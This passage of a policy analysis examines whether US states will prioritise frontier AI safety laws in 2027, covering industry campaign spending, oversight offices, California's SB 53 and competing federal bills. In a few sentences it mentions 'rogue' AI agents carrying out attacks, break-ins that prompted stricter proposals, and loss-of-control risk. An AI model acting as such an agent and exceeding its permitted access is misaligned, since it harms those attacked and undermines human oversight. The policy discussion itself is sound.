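Campaign spending could change state priorities by changing how much legislators expect a frontier AI bill to hurt them politically, even in races that have nothing to do with AI. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes a patchwork of state AI rules. Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic.

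Single races, such as Doug Fiefia's win in Utah, are poor evidence of whether industry spending deters legislators. A better test would compare the legislators who sponsored frontier bills in 2026. If spending deters them, those in states where industry groups spent heavily should be less likely to sponsor such bills again, and fewer colleagues should join them. Legislators will file most of the relevant bills between January and March.

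### Offices with a duty to watch

A subject with no committee or agency gets little routine attention, according to punctuated equilibrium theory. A permanent office could change that, because its staff would have to collect reports, publish figures and request a budget every year. It would also produce the kind of indicators states lacked when their task forces wrote about AI.

Early evidence for this comes from California. The October hearing where Bauer-Kahan promised new bills was an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53. Legislators had results to review because the law had been in force for ten months and required companies to report safety problems to a state office. They concluded that the law needed strengthening.

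New York is setting up two AI bodies. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She has also created a research center to study whether AI systems are safe and secure, can produce dangerous results or can compromise privacy (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The state's frontier safety law created the oversight office, which gives its staff a reason to keep working on catastrophic risk. The center's subject is much broader, and its staff could easily spend most of their time on privacy.

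California's auditing system will take longer. Newsom's order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its procedures and criteria for independent verification organizations by May 1, 2027, after many states' sessions have ended. The order also appears to move the deadline for the auditor registry from January 2029, the date set in the law, to December 2027. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing.

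In 2026, Virginia ordered a study of independent verification organizations, a subject closer to frontier safety than hiring software or state purchasing. But these organizations can check a hiring tool as easily as a frontier model, so the study could focus mostly on discrimination. Its findings will be more relevant to catastrophic risk if they treat large-scale harm as a separate problem.

In November 2025, Attorneys General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced a joint AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. Less than a year later, other attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. The task force may help smaller offices learn about AI, but it cannot make rules, and members may find it awkward to discuss a partner's security failures. So far, individual investigations have done more than the task force to bring loss of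 control to state officials' attention.

### What Congress might do

Federal action could encourage or discourage state laws on frontier AI. Legislators who expect Congress to override their laws may decide that a frontier bill is wasted effort, or they may hurry to pass one, hoping that Congress will copy it or leave it in place. A federal standard that states could exceed would probably encourage further laws, while a federal ban on state AI laws would stop them.

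As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither, but its proposals had become much stricter. The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have required developers to disclose and report risks. By September, after the break-ins, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws.

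Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went further with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on rogue agents and said he would propose making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley's position and the letter from 15 Republican attorneys general suggest that the break-ins divided Republicans on an issue where the White House had mostly prevailed.

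Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 has to start again. Most state legislatures will therefore begin their sessions with the same authority over frontier models they had in 2026, and with no federal law that could override their own. Hearings in the new Congress will overlap with the busiest months of the state sessions, so state legislators will have to guess what Congress will do.

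California has acted without waiting for the federal government. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the state's recommendations or treat them as a minimum, and in his order he blamed federal inaction for the state's need to act. Legislators in small states could see the same situation as a reason to leave the matter to Congress, and only their bill filings will show how they respond.

The Senate negotiators' bill would also make state priorities harder to measure. It would create a federal power to block models, which is stronger than anything in the three state laws, and would stop more states from passing their own. The number of state frontier safety laws would then stop growing because officials had begun to take catastrophic risk more seriously.

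### What to check in the 2027 sessions

Three measures have a baseline from 2026 or earlier:

- **Where legislators introduce frontier bills.** In early March 2026, IAPP's tracker listed bills with provisions on frontier or general-purpose models in 10 states. The number for early March 2027 should be clearly higher if the incidents reached new states. The most telling additions would be the states whose attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and the four that had no session in 2026. Because AI bills of every kind may multiply, the frontier share of the tracker (13 of 57 bills in 2026) matters as well as the number of states.
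- **What new charters ask.** None of the 16 recent task force proposals that the Kansas Health Institute summarized named weapons, loss of control or frontier models. Three or four new charters that did would be a real change, and they would probably come before any laws, because a study is cheaper and easier to pass.
- **How many states enact a frontier safety law.** If the laws spread at the pace of the 2026 season, four or five states would have one by the end of the 2027 season. Eight or more, with at least one led by Republicans, would be hard to explain without the incidents. If the total stays at five or below and Congress has not intervened, the break-ins probably made the leading states stricter without changing what the others prioritize.
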